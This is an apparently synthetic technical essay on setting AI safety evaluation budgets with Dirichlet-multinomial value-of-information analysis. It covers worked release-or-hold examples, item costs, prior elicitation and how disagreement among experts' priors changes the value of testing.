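# Setting a safety evaluation budget in advance with the Dirichlet-multinomial value of information

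## What it means to value an evaluation before running it

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer runs on an AI model to learn how often it behaves harmfully, and how badly. Each scored test is called an item, such as one prompt with one response, or one run of an agent through a task. Items cost money because people have to write them, computers have to run them, and a person or a second model has to grade the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. So before running an evaluation, a developer needs to decide how many items are worth buying.

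Decision theory offers a way to value an evaluation before running it. An evaluation is worth paying for because its results might change what the developer does next. If the developer can say in advance which results would change the decision, how probable those results are, and how much the better decision would be worth, they can calculate the evaluation's expected value before collecting any data. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis. A "posterior" is what someone believes after seeing data, and preposterior analysis works out what those beliefs could be, and how they would change the decision, before the data exist.

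Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), at Harvard Business School, developed the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* for problems such as whether to accept a lot of 1,000 parts after inspecting some of them. Health economists later adopted it. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, used it to assess whether a new Alzheimer's drug needed more research. A lot with an unknown fraction of defective parts is similar to a model with an unknown rate of serious failures, and most of the 1961 method also applies to safety evaluations.

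### The order of reasoning

Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a decision as a game of four moves between the decision maker and chance. The decision maker first picks an experiment, which may be no experiment at all, and chance determines the result. The decision maker then picks a final action, and chance reveals the true state of the world, which determines the payoff.

The analysis works backwards from the results an experiment might give. For a candidate experiment of, say, 200 items, the analyst imagines one possible result, updates the prior beliefs on it, and finds the action with the highest expected payoff. After doing this for every possible result, the analyst averages the payoffs of these best actions, weighting each by the probability of its result under current beliefs. The analyst then compares that average with the expected payoff of the best action available without a test. Repeating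 the calculation for other sizes, such as 50 or 400 items, lets the analyst choose among them.

We write u(a, θ) for the payoff of action a when the truth is θ, and x for the results of n items.

- The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the n items instead of deciding now, before subtracting their cost: EVSI(n) = Eₓ[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | x)] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ)).
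- The value of perfect information is the same gain if the developer learned θ exactly: E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ)).
- The net gain of sampling is EVSI minus the cost of the sample. With a price of s per item it is EVSI(n) − sn, and the best sample size is the n that makes it largest.

EVSI is never negative, since a developer can always ignore a result, and it can't exceed the value of perfect information. The net gain, which is EVSI minus the cost of the evaluation, can easily be negative.

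Subtracting a cost from a value only makes sense if both are in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer allow any unit, provided that consequences measured in it can be added and the decision maker values each further unit about equally over the range in question. A clinic director might measure both cost and value in patients cured. A scientist might measure them in observations, if willing to make ten more for every unit cut from the squared error of an estimate. The requirement that each further unit have about equal value is restrictive when one possible consequence is a catastrophe.

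### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model is either sound or flawed, and the developer thinks it sound with probability 0.7. Releasing a sound model earns $100,000, releasing a flawed one loses $200,000, and holding the model back earns nothing. One test is available. A sound model passes it 70% of the time and a flawed model 20% of the time. The payoffs are invented, but the probabilities are those of an example in Raiffa and Schlaifer, and they combine like this:

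| | Model sound | Model flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Test failed | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Without the test, release has an expected payoff of 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $200,000 = $10,000. That beats holding, so the developer would release.

If the model passes, the chance that it is sound rises to 0.49/0.55, about 0.89, and the expected payoff of release is about $67,300. If it fails, the chance drops to 0.21/0.45, about 0.47, and the expected payoff of release is −$60,000, so the developer would hold. Averaging over the two results gives 0.55 × $67,300 + 0.45 × $0, or $37,000. The EVSI is therefore $37,000 − $10,000 = $27,000. With perfect information the developer would release only sound models and expect 0.7 × $100,000 = $70,000, so the value of perfect information is $60,000.

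At a price of $5,000, the test has a net gain of $22,000. At $30,000, it has a net gain of −$3,000, and the developer should skip it, even though the test would reverse the decision 45% of the time. The original example in Raiffa and Schlaifer has the same outcome. A firm must decide whether to hand-adjust a component before installing it in an electronic system, and the only available test is expensive and fallible. The test result would determine which action the firm prefers, but expected utility is 76 with the test and 82 without it, so the firm should adjust the component without testing.

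A test can also have no value. If the loss from releasing a flawed model is cut to $50,000, release is worth $55,000 without the test and still worth $20,000 if the model fails the test. The developer would release either way, so the EVSI is zero. The value of perfect information is still $15,000, because certainty that the model was flawed would change the decision. This test cannot provide that certainty. This is why Claxton and colleagues treat a value of perfect information above the cost of research as a necessary but not sufficient condition for doing the research.

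The ceiling is still useful because it is easy to compute, and Raiffa and Schlaifer advise starting with it. If perfect information is worth $60,000 and items cost $20 each, any sample of more than 3,000 items would cost more than it could be worth, and the developer knows this before modelling any sample. Each further calculation tightens the bound. In the first version of the example, the single test leaves $60,000 − $27,000 = $33,000 of expected loss that better information could still remove, so nothing bought in addition to that test can be worth more than that.

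EVSI typically rises fast with sample size, then flattens as it nears the ceiling. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) estimates the EVSI of a proposed two-arm medical trial at about £97 with 20 patients per arm, £243 with 150, and £320 with 2,000, close to the ceiling of about £329. Going from 150 to 2,000 patients per arm makes the trial about thirteen times as large and adds £77. EVSI in this example also depends heavily on the prior. Across twelve alternative sets of starting probabilities, the EVSI of the largest trial ranged from about £78 to £339.

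### Counting outcomes with a Dirichlet prior

Real evaluations return counts in several categories. In an invented example, each item costs $20 and is rated safe, borderline or serious, with severity scores of 0, 1 and 10. If the probability of each category is unknown but the same for every item, and the items are independent, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. This extends counting heads in coin flips to more than two outcomes.

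The developer does not know the shares, so the calculation needs a probability distribution over them. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αⱼ for each category and a density proportional to the product of the shares θⱼ, each raised to the power αⱼ − 1. With two categories, it reduces to the beta distribution. In the example, the prior is Dirichlet(48, 1.5, 0.5). The sum of the parameters is the concentration, α = 50, and the expected share of each category is its parameter divided by α, which gives 96% safe, 3% borderline and 1% serious.

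Gundersen's *Understanding Dirichlet–Multinomial Models* shows that multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed counts gives another Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the old ones plus the counts. Suppose 100 items come back as 97 safe, 2 borderline and 1 serious. The new distribution is Dirichlet(145, 3.5, 1.5), with a concentration of 150. The expected share of serious outcomes is 1.5/150, still 1%, because the share in the sample matches the prior's. With no serious items it would have fallen to 0.33%, and with two it would have risen to 1.67%. The prior's concentration measures its weight in items, so a prior with a concentration of 50 gets a third of the total weight when combined with a sample of 100.

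This convenience matters more before the data are collected than after, because preposterior analysis requires a developer to update on every result that might occur, not just the one that does. With 100 items in three categories, there are 5,151 possible results. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought this would be impractical for all but tiny problems unless every posterior had the same mathematical form, so that one formula could cover them all. They worked this out for two categories, with a beta prior. The five processes they treat don't include sampling in more than two categories, but the same logic applies.

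What remains is the probability of each of those 5,151 results as seen today. Since the shares are unknown, the multinomial formula has to be averaged over the prior, which gives the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. For counts x₁, …, x_K summing to n,

P(x₁, …, x_K) = [n! Γ(α) / Γ(n + α)] × ∏ⱼ [Γ(xⱼ + αⱼ) / (xⱼ! Γ(αⱼ))],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (for whole numbers, Γ(m) = (m − 1)!).

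These forecasts are more spread out than one might expect. If the rate of serious outcomes were known to be 1%, the chance of seeing none in 100 items would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Under the prior in the example, which has the same expected rate, the chance is 57%. It is higher because the developer's 1% is an average over many possible models, most with rates well below 1% and a few with rates well above. Seeing no serious outcomes in 100 items is therefore the most likely result, and it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

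### Exchangeable items

All of this assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In the example, a serious outcome followed by a safe one has probability (0.5/50) × (48/51), and a safe outcome followed by a serious one has probability (48/50) × (0.5/51). Both come to 0.94%.

Exchangeable outcomes are independent once the shares are known, but they need not be independent before then. Before the test, the chance that the next item is serious is 1%. After a single serious outcome, it is 1.5/51, or 2.9%. If the developer treated the items as independent from the start, it would learn nothing about the second from the first, and there would be no point in buying any. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of outcomes could go on indefinitely and every reordering of it is equally probable, then one may treat the outcomes as independent draws from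 a single unknown distribution, which the Dirichlet prior describes.

In a value calculation, the assumption means that each new item adds one full unit to the evidence, so n items raise the concentration from α to α + n. It also means that the tested items come from the same source as the cases the decision is about. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) makes this second part explicit in a medical setting. It assumes that existing patients and patients in a future study are exchangeable, and uses this to show that EVSI never falls as the sample grows and converges to the value of perfect information.

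Some evaluations violate the sampling assumption. Ten rewordings of one prompt are not ten independent draws. A red teamer, someone who deliberately attacks a model to find its failures, learns from each success and tries similar attacks again. Prompts written by researchers may not resemble what the public types. In each case the formula still returns a dollar figure, with no sign that the assumption has failed. That figure will usually be too high, because the formula treats the evaluation as providing more evidence about the real question than it does.

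### Value, precision and power

Most advice on sample size does not mention value. One tradition is to collect data until the estimate is precise enough. *Closed form expressions for Bayesian sample size* (Clarke and Yuan, 2006) derives minimum sample sizes from how concentrated the posterior should be. Optstop, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also aims for precision but collects data in stages. It stops sampling when the credible interval (the range that probably contains the true rate) is narrow enough or has stopped changing.

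In another tradition, the goal is power, the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting AI evaluations, evaluators would report a power analysis or some other justification of their sample size, along with their assumptions about independence. A third approach uses an existing benchmark as the standard. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays public results to see whether a fraction of the tasks would have given the same verdict between two systems as the full set.

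In the running example, estimating a rate of serious outcomes near 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,520 items, or $30,400. A 95% chance of seeing at least one serious outcome if the true rate is 1% takes 299 items, or $5,980. These rules would give the same sample sizes if items cost $500 instead of $20, or if the model were going to a hundred users instead of a hundred million. Neither rule can give a sample size of zero, which is the right answer when no plausible result would change the decision. Value-based sizing accounts for item cost and the number of users, and it can give zero. It can also give a far larger sample than these rules when the stakes are high and the decision is close.

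Claxton and colleagues argue that a policy of demanding the same standard of evidence for every technology cannot be efficient, regardless of what is already known, how many patients could benefit and how much more data would cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that most statisticians regard the conventional 5% and 95% levels with a "superstitious awe" that other people reserve for the number thirteen.

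The older rules still have some merit. A value calculation uses the developer's own prior and payoffs, and outsiders may trust neither. A regulator can check that an interval is narrow without agreeing on how bad a serious failure would be. Value-based sizing therefore determines how much a developer with given beliefs and stakes should spend, which may be less than it needs to spend to convince anyone else.

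### How near published practice comes

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the European AI Office, write that measuring how much information an evaluation provides about a risk, and weighing that against its burden, remains an open challenge. They suggest starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more burdensome ones when the first are inconclusive, but they do not put the information and the burden in a common unit.

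Bayesian methods are used in AI evaluation, but mostly after the data have been collected. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the uncertainty in a benchmark score that arises because the same prompt can produce different outcomes on repeated runs. A few works from 2026 do put a price on information. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) compares decisions about which model to deploy for which tasks and finds, in one calculation, a gap of roughly $35,000 that better information about model quality would close. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates teams of people and AI agents that pay for observations before settling on a way of working. It finds that the observations can reduce errors and still cost more than they earn, which is equivalent to a negative net gain of sampling. Neither work is about safety testing.

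*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) presents the most similar framework, which helps companies decide which AI projects to try out. It uses the value of perfect information as a ceiling on a pilot's value, then computes the EVSI of the proposed pilot, assuming normally distributed outcomes. All its cases are synthetic. In one, a pilot of a tool that recommends refunds to human staff costs $80,000 and has a ceiling of $157,211 and an EVSI of $151,051, so it is worth funding. In another, a live pilot of an agent that would issue refunds on its own costs $200,000, which exceeds its ceiling of $88,629, so it can be rejected without computing an EVSI.

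In a third case, an agent that issues refunds after human approval has the highest EVSI in the set, $335,104 against a cost of $140,000. But a separate risk rule forbids expanding that agent at the proposed scale, whatever the pilot finds. Srivastava therefore does not treat the EVSI as a reason to fund the pilot and recommends redesigning the project. That seems right, since by definition information has no value for a decision it cannot change. The $335,104 would apply only if the company were free to approve the expansion.

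For the autonomous refund agent, the framework allows a $15,000 trial in "shadow" mode, in which the agent makes decisions that are not carried out. The trial would reveal error rates but not savings. Srivastava sets its EVSI for the value decision at zero and does not model the value of the risk information, which is what a safety evaluation mainly provides.

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to use the expected value of sample information (EVSI) to set the budget of an AI safety evaluation. One passage in Srivastava comes close. In it, a company plants 59 unsafe attempts to learn how often its controls stop such attempts before they do damage. The prior is Beta(14, 6), with a mean stop rate of 70%, and expansion would bring an operating gain of $1.5 million. Under those assumptions, the EVSI is $364,648, compared with a value of perfect information of $1,139,964. The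 calculation uses a conjugate prior, but it covers only two outcomes and one sample size, which is also the number of attempts an ordinary 95% confidence rule gives for showing that the controls stop at least 95% of attempts. Srivastava does not examine whether 30 or 300 attempts would have had a larger net gain.

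## Writing down the decision, the costs and the prior

Srivastava could value the planted attempts only after choosing an operating gain, a rule for expanding and a prior. Every value calculation depends on choices like these, and the arithmetic can't correct a bad one. Before sizing a safety evaluation, a developer has to write down the actions it is choosing between, the outcome categories, the cost of errors, the price per item and the prior.

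### The actions a result could change

In the invented example, a model would handle 100,000 uses over 100 days before a successor replaces it. The developer can release the model or hold it back. If released, the model brings $5 of benefit per use, net of the expected compensation to users for borderline outcomes. Each serious outcome does $1,000 of harm. If θ is the rate of serious outcomes, release is worth 100,000 × ($5 − $1,000θ), and holding the model back is worth nothing. The break-even rate θ* is therefore $5/$1,000, or 0.5%.

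Under the prior, the expected rate of serious outcomes is 1%. Release therefore has an expected payoff of −$500,000, and the developer would hold without a test. A test has value only because it might justify release. With perfect information, the developer would release whenever the rate was below 0.5%, which has a probability of 52% under the prior. Perfect information is therefore worth about $178,000. At $20 per item, a sample of more than about 8,900 items would cost more than any information it could provide is worth.

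Before any of this, the developer writes down the best and worst results the test could give, and what it would do after each. If it would do the same thing either way, for example because a contract commits it to release or a law forbids release, the evaluation has no decision value. The developer may still have other reasons to run it, such as a legal duty or plans for the next model. Those plans involve a decision too, which belongs in the calculation with its own actions and payoffs.

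Published thresholds sometimes connect a result to an action. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The company wrote that preliminary evaluations could not rule out that level for its Astra model, which was then unreleased. If a developer treats a model as Critical until someone shows otherwise, another successful attack does not change the classification, and only failures could.

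The same result can also inform someone else's decision, with different actions and stakes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the result supported the Critical rating OpenAI had given the model at launch and led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences.

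Leaving out an available action also distorts the value of information. Suppose the developer could release the model behind a filter that costs $1 per use and stops nine in ten serious outcomes. Filtered release is worth $4 − $100θ per use, or $300,000 in expectation. It beats holding the model back if the rate of serious outcomes is below 4%, and beats unfiltered release if the rate is above 0.11%. The developer would choose it without a test, and few results would change that choice, so the value of perfect information falls from $178,000 to about $25,000. A developer who forgot about the filter would overpay for testing and miss the best action. The running example has no such filter.

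### Categories and severity scores

Every item must fall into exactly one category, and graders must be able to tell the categories apart. The severity scores put the categories on a common scale. If a borderline outcome scores 1 and a serious one scores 10, the developer would accept up to ten extra borderline outcomes to prevent one serious one. A good way to set the scores is to ask the developer directly how many they would accept.

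Under the prior Dirichlet(48, 1.5, 0.5), the expected score of one item is (1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)/50 = 0.13. The expected squared score is (1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100)/50 = 1.03. The predictive variance v is therefore 1.03 − 0.13² = 1.0131. Serious outcomes contribute 1.00 of the expected squared score of 1.03, although the developer expects them in only 1% of items.

This variance matters because of a result by Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023), in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*. They prove that when errors cost their squared size, the value of a given number of items is proportional to v. The same result shows what a developer loses by merging categories. A merged category takes the average score of its members, weighted by their expected shares, and v shrinks:

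| What graders record | v | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, borderline, serious | 1.013 | none |
| Serious or not serious | 0.984 | 3% |
| Safe or unsafe | 0.406 | 60% |

Merging the safe and borderline categories loses almost none of a sample's value because their scores are close, but merging borderline and serious loses 60% of it, whatever the sample size.

Merging grades can also lead to the wrong release decision. Suppose 4 of 100 items come back unsafe. If all four were borderline, the expected rate of serious outcomes would fall to 0.5/150, or 0.33%, and the developer should release. If all four were serious, it would rise to 4.5/150, or 3%, and the developer should hold. A developer who recorded only "unsafe" would still expect a rate of 1% and would hold in both cases. Many benchmarks merge grades in this way by publishing a single pass rate. Keeping the finer grades takes little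 extra work if the grader has to read the response anyway.

### The cost of a wrong decision

The two possible errors in the example are releasing the model when the true rate is 2%, which loses $1.5 million, and holding it when the true rate is 0.1%, which forgoes $400,000. These figures depend on whose losses the developer counts.

Suppose the developer bears $200 of the $1,000 of harm from a serious outcome, in refunds and legal costs, and users and other people bear the other $800. If the developer counts only its own $200, its break-even rate is 2.5% instead of 0.5%. It would release without a test, expecting to earn $300,000, and perfect information is worth about $37,200 to it. The largest sample it could justify drops from about 8,900 items to about 1,860. If its own share were $20, perfect information would be worth less than a cent and it should not buy even one item, although the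 model is equally dangerous in all three cases.

Counting more harm doesn't always raise the value of a test. At $10,000 per serious outcome, the break-even rate is 0.05% and the value of perfect information falls to about $59,000, because holding is very likely to be right. So a small testing budget can reflect either indifference to other people's losses or a well-founded decision to hold. It is easy to tell which once the developer has written down its payoffs.

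A developer who values the test only for its own release leaves out what other people can gain from the results. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that a thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. The same capabilities soon become much cheaper to use, so results from an expensive model help people prepare for cheap models that arrive later.

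Testing also has a cost from delay, which depends on what the developer would have done without the test. Suppose the test takes ten days and the successor's arrival date is fixed, so a release after the test earns 90% of its full payoff. A developer that counts all harm would otherwise hold, and its ceiling falls by a tenth, from $178,000 to $160,000. A developer that counts only its own costs would otherwise release on the first day, so it gives up ten days of expected profit whatever the test finds, and its ceiling falls from $37,200 to about $3,500. Companies that already plan to release therefore face the strongest commercial pressure against testing.

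Some decisions are a matter of degree, such as how many staff should monitor the model after release. These decisions require an accurate estimate of average severity, and the usual assumption is that an error costs k times its square. The developer finds the loss scale k by pricing one error of a known size. If misjudging average severity by 0.1 would waste $10,000, then k = $10,000/0.1² = $1,000,000, and an error of 0.2 would cost $40,000. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but in safety an underestimate usually does more damage. Fleischhacker and colleagues would also prefer an asymmetric loss for their own application, forecasting product demand, but it has no closed form.

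### The price of an item

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for running models and grading the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. An evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper.

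| One item | Price |
|---|---|
| Agent run, leaderboard average | $1.84 |
| Zero Energy run, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) |
| Zero Energy run, GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
| PaperBench paper | $475 |

Averages like the first row can mislead, because the cost of one full benchmark run on that leaderboard varied by four orders of magnitude. Part of the spread comes from the model under test. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens on an easier cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The software around the model also affects the cost, which differed 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks in a comparison described by Hugging Face.

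Grading an item can cost more than running it. On PaperBench, one attempt at a paper costs about $400 in model time, and grading it with a small model adds $66. Using o1 as the judge instead would raise the grading cost to about $830 and the total to more than $1,200. The same budget would cover more than twice as many items with the small judge, so before paying for o1, a developer should ask whether it would change enough grades to justify running fewer items.

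Old prices don't reliably predict new ones. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) analysed benchmark costs from April 2024 to November 2025 in *The Price of Progress*. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. But the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. If that trend continued, a developer who paid $20 per item last year could pay $60 to $360 per item to run the same items on this year's best model.

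Intuition about how settings affect cost is unreliable too. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one set of runs cost $26,098 at the maximum reasoning setting and $49,791 with reasoning turned off. Running a dozen trial items with the actual model, settings and grader will give a better cost estimate than any published table.

The cost of building a test is separate from the price of running it. Fleischhacker and colleagues write the cost of a sample of n items as K + sn, where K is a fixed cost and s is the price per item. K affects whether to sample at all, but not the best number of items once the developer decides to sample. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, while its 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 at the median price. A thirteenth run would have cost about $168, but spreading the five months over the 12 runs would make it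 seem very expensive. Once the range exists, its construction cost is irrelevant to later decisions about using it.

Sharing also helps most with the fixed cost. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying for overlapping runs because they publish only a single score, not the underlying results. With published item-level results, a second evaluator could use a smaller sample, provided that it trusts how the first one ran the test.

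### Setting the prior

Statisticians call the parameters of a Dirichlet prior pseudo-counts because they enter the calculation exactly as observed counts would. The developer sets them by choosing the expected shares and the concentration α.

An expert who has never heard of a Dirichlet distribution can still supply the prior's mean and its concentration, α. The developer first asks what share of items the expert expects in each category, then how far a particular result would change that expectation. Suppose the expert expects 1% of outcomes to be serious and says that 100 items without a serious outcome would lower this to about 0.33%. Under the prior, observing n items without a serious outcome multiplies the expected rate by α/(α + n). The expected rate falls to one third of its original value after 100 items, so α = 50.

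The developer should then show the expert what those answers imply. With an expected rate of 1% and α = 50, the median rate of serious outcomes is 0.46%. There is a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 3.8%, and an 8% chance that it is below one in 10,000. If the expert finds any of these figures absurd, at least one of their answers doesn't match what they believe. This check is worth doing because the best sample size can depend heavily on α.

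Experts can all make the same mistake. After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This was an informal remark about a single test, but AISI had built the range itself.

The prior can also come from an earlier model's results. Suppose the developer tested the previous version on 500 items and found 480 safe, 15 borderline and 5 serious. If it treats each old item as worth a tenth of a new one, the pseudo-counts are 48, 1.5 and 0.5, which is the prior in the running example. Statisticians call a prior built from discounted data a power prior.

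The discount should reflect how much models change between versions. With an expected rate of 1% and α = 50, the standard deviation of the new model's true rate is about 1.4 percentage points. A developer with records from several generations can compare that with how far the rate has moved in the past. A fixed discount is flawed because α keeps growing with the old sample, even though more data about the old model can't make the new one more like it. If the developer had tested the old model on 5,000 items, keeping a tenth of that count would give α = 500 and a standard deviation of 0.44 points. When the old sample is large, the developer should base α on the typical change between versions, and extra old items should barely increase it.

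Sometimes the success rate jumps from one model to the next. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A prior for the newer models that gave Sol's failures nearly full weight would have been badly wrong.

A mixture of two priors can represent this possibility. The developer might give 90% weight to the running prior and 10% to a "jump" prior, Beta(1, 9), under which the expected rate of serious outcomes is 10%. If 2 of the first 10 items are serious, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the jump prior from 10% to 63%. Updating each prior is still simple arithmetic, but the simplest formulas for the value of a sample no longer apply directly.

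The full set of inputs for the running example is:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions | Release for 100,000 uses, or hold |
| Benefit of release | $5 per use |
| Harm from a serious outcome | $1,000, including harm to others |
| Break-even rate (θ*) | 0.5% |
| Severity scores | 0, 1 and 10 |
| Loss scale (k) | $1,000,000 |
| Price per item (s) | $20 |
| Fixed cost and delay | None: the test exists and runs overnight |
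| Prior | Dirichlet(48, 1.5, 0.5), so α = 50 |
| Predictive variance (v) | 1.0131 |

### What a Dirichlet prior cannot express

A model that often gives borderline answers probably gives more serious ones too. A Dirichlet prior can't represent this. Any two shares in a Dirichlet distribution are negatively correlated, because more of one category leaves less room for the others. In the example, the correlation between the borderline and serious shares is about −0.02. If 100 items include ten borderline outcomes and no serious ones, the expected rate of serious outcomes falls to 0.33%, exactly as it would after 100 safe items. Most safety researchers would be more worried by the result with ten borderline outcomes.

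Fleischhacker and colleagues call this the family's most glaring weakness. They give the example of product demand, where a day with 100 sales should make 99 and 101 seem more likely but doesn't under a Dirichlet prior. They defend the family by noting that a standard estimator from survival analysis also ignores such correlations and has performed well in a similar inventory problem. That is only modestly reassuring for safety testing, where common mild failures may be the only warning of rare severe ones.

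The prior is also limited by having a single concentration, α. A developer may have years of data on borderline outcomes and almost none on serious ones, but the same α has to represent its confidence about both.

Fleischhacker and colleagues point to the logistic-normal distribution as a richer alternative. Under it, the logarithms of the ratios between shares, here borderline to safe and serious to safe, are jointly normal. Each log-ratio has its own mean and variance, and the developer can choose the correlation between them. For example, the variances could be equal and the correlation 0.7. If the developer then learned that the borderline-to-safe ratio was three times its median, the median serious-to-safe ratio would rise by a factor of 3^0.7, or about 2.2.

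With this more flexible prior, the posterior is no longer in the same family as the prior, so the developer loses the closed form and has to simulate. For three categories, the developer also has to supply five numbers instead of three, including a correlation that it may have little evidence about. A reasonable compromise is to use the Dirichlet for a first estimate and simulate with the flexible prior if borderline outcomes are likely to determine the decision.

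Very small parameters cause a different problem. Suppose the developer adds a fourth category, catastrophic, and gives it a parameter of 0.01, leaving α at about 50. The expected rate is one in 5,000, but the prior puts a 91% probability on the true rate being below one in a million, and 97% on seeing no catastrophic outcomes in 1,000 items. A single catastrophic outcome would raise the expected rate a hundredfold, to 2%. Few people hold beliefs like these, and a developer who typed 0.01 to mean "rare" has claimed far more than it intended. A parameter of exactly zero would be an even stronger claim, because no result could then raise the category's probability.

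The severity score makes this worse. If a catastrophic outcome scores 1,000, adding the new category raises the predictive variance from about 1 to about 200. Under squared error, almost all the value of testing comes from a category that the developer has never observed and has described with a single guess. A developer worried about such outcomes would do better to look for them with a separate test designed to provoke them.

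### When people disagree about the prior

Colleagues, auditors and regulators may each have a different, defensible prior. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* recommends computing the value of information under every prior in the set and comparing the whole range with the price. If the whole range is above the price, the research is worthwhile whichever prior is right. If the whole range is below the price, the research isn't worth buying under any of the priors. If the price falls inside the range, the decision depends on which prior is used, and the evidence doesn't settle that choice.

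In the paper's medical example, the value of perfect information ranges from £84 to £514 per patient depending on the prior, and is £329 under the reference prior. Research is worthwhile under every prior if the threshold is £50 per patient, and under none if it is £800. At £250, research is clearly worthwhile under the reference prior but not worthwhile under some of the others.

The upper end of £514 is surprising because none of the twelve starting priors gives more than £349. It comes from a weighted average of two priors that favour different treatments. The choice looks fairly clear under either prior alone but is a tie under their average, and information is most useful when a decision is close.

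The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose two colleagues keep α at 50 but expect serious outcomes at rates of 0.3% and 3%:

| Expected rate of serious outcomes | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Release | $172,000 |
| 1% | Hold | $178,000 |
| 3% | Hold | $16,000 |
| 0.5% (93% weight on the first prior, 7% on the third) | Tie | $345,000 |

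The most worried colleague has the least reason to pay for a test, because holding already looks right to them. A sample of 1,000 items costs $20,000, which is more than it could be worth to that colleague. The other two would need to compute its EVSI to know whether it is worth buying. A sample of 20,000 items costs $400,000, which is too expensive under every prior in the table and under any average of them.

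Averaging the experts' priors is a common way to settle a disagreement, and here it nearly doubles the apparent value of testing. $345,000 is the correct ceiling if the developer holds the averaged belief, but if the average is a compromise that nobody holds, it is more honest to report the range.

A decision maker can also act without choosing a single prior. One cautious rule picks the action with the highest expected payoff under its least favourable prior. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* puts the value of perfect information under this rule at about £189 per patient in the medical example. In other problems, the value under this rule can exceed the value under every individual prior. Suppose one action wins 1 in the first of two states and loses 1 in the second, another action does the reverse, and the states can have any probabilities. Without information, the cautious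 rule values either action at −1. Perfect information guarantees +1, a gain of 2, although no single prior gives a gain above 1. A regulator who follows this rule may therefore be right to demand more testing than any individual expert would pay for.

Under the same rule, free information cannot harm a decision maker who may ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example in which the decision maker must let the result determine the action, and free information has negative value. A company that commits in advance to release after a pass and hold after a failure can no longer ignore a weak test, so it should check that the test is good enough to base the release decision on.

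## The value of a sample when the aim is an accurate estimate

With the inputs written down, the easiest sample to value is one that serves an estimate, such as the estimate of average severity that sets the number of monitoring staff, with errors priced at k times their square. Sample-size problems of this kind usually need numerical integration, and the statistician Dennis Lindley called the question of sample size "embarrassingly difficult to answer". For squared error, Fleischhacker and colleagues proved an exact formula:

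EVSI(n) = k n v / ((n + α)(1 + α)),

where n is the number of items, v the predictive variance and α the concentration of the Dirichlet prior.

### Deriving the formula

Write wⱼ for the severity score of category j and θⱼ for its unknown share. The model's average severity is μ = Σ wⱼθⱼ, and an estimate a costs k(a − μ)². For any choice of a,

E(a − μ)² = (a − E(μ))² + Var(μ).

The developer controls only the first term, which is zero when a equals the mean, E(μ). So the best estimate is the mean, 0.13 in the running example, and the remaining expected loss is k Var(μ).

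After seeing results x, the developer does the same with updated beliefs. It reports the posterior mean E(μ | x) and expects to lose k Var(μ | x). The sample is worth the average drop in this loss, k[Var(μ) − E(Var(μ | x))]. The law of total variance splits Var(μ) into the average posterior variance and the variance of the posterior mean, so what is left is

EVSI = k Var(E(μ | x)).

A sample is worth k times the variance, calculated before sampling, of the estimate the developer will have afterward. A test that could change the estimate only slightly is therefore worth little.

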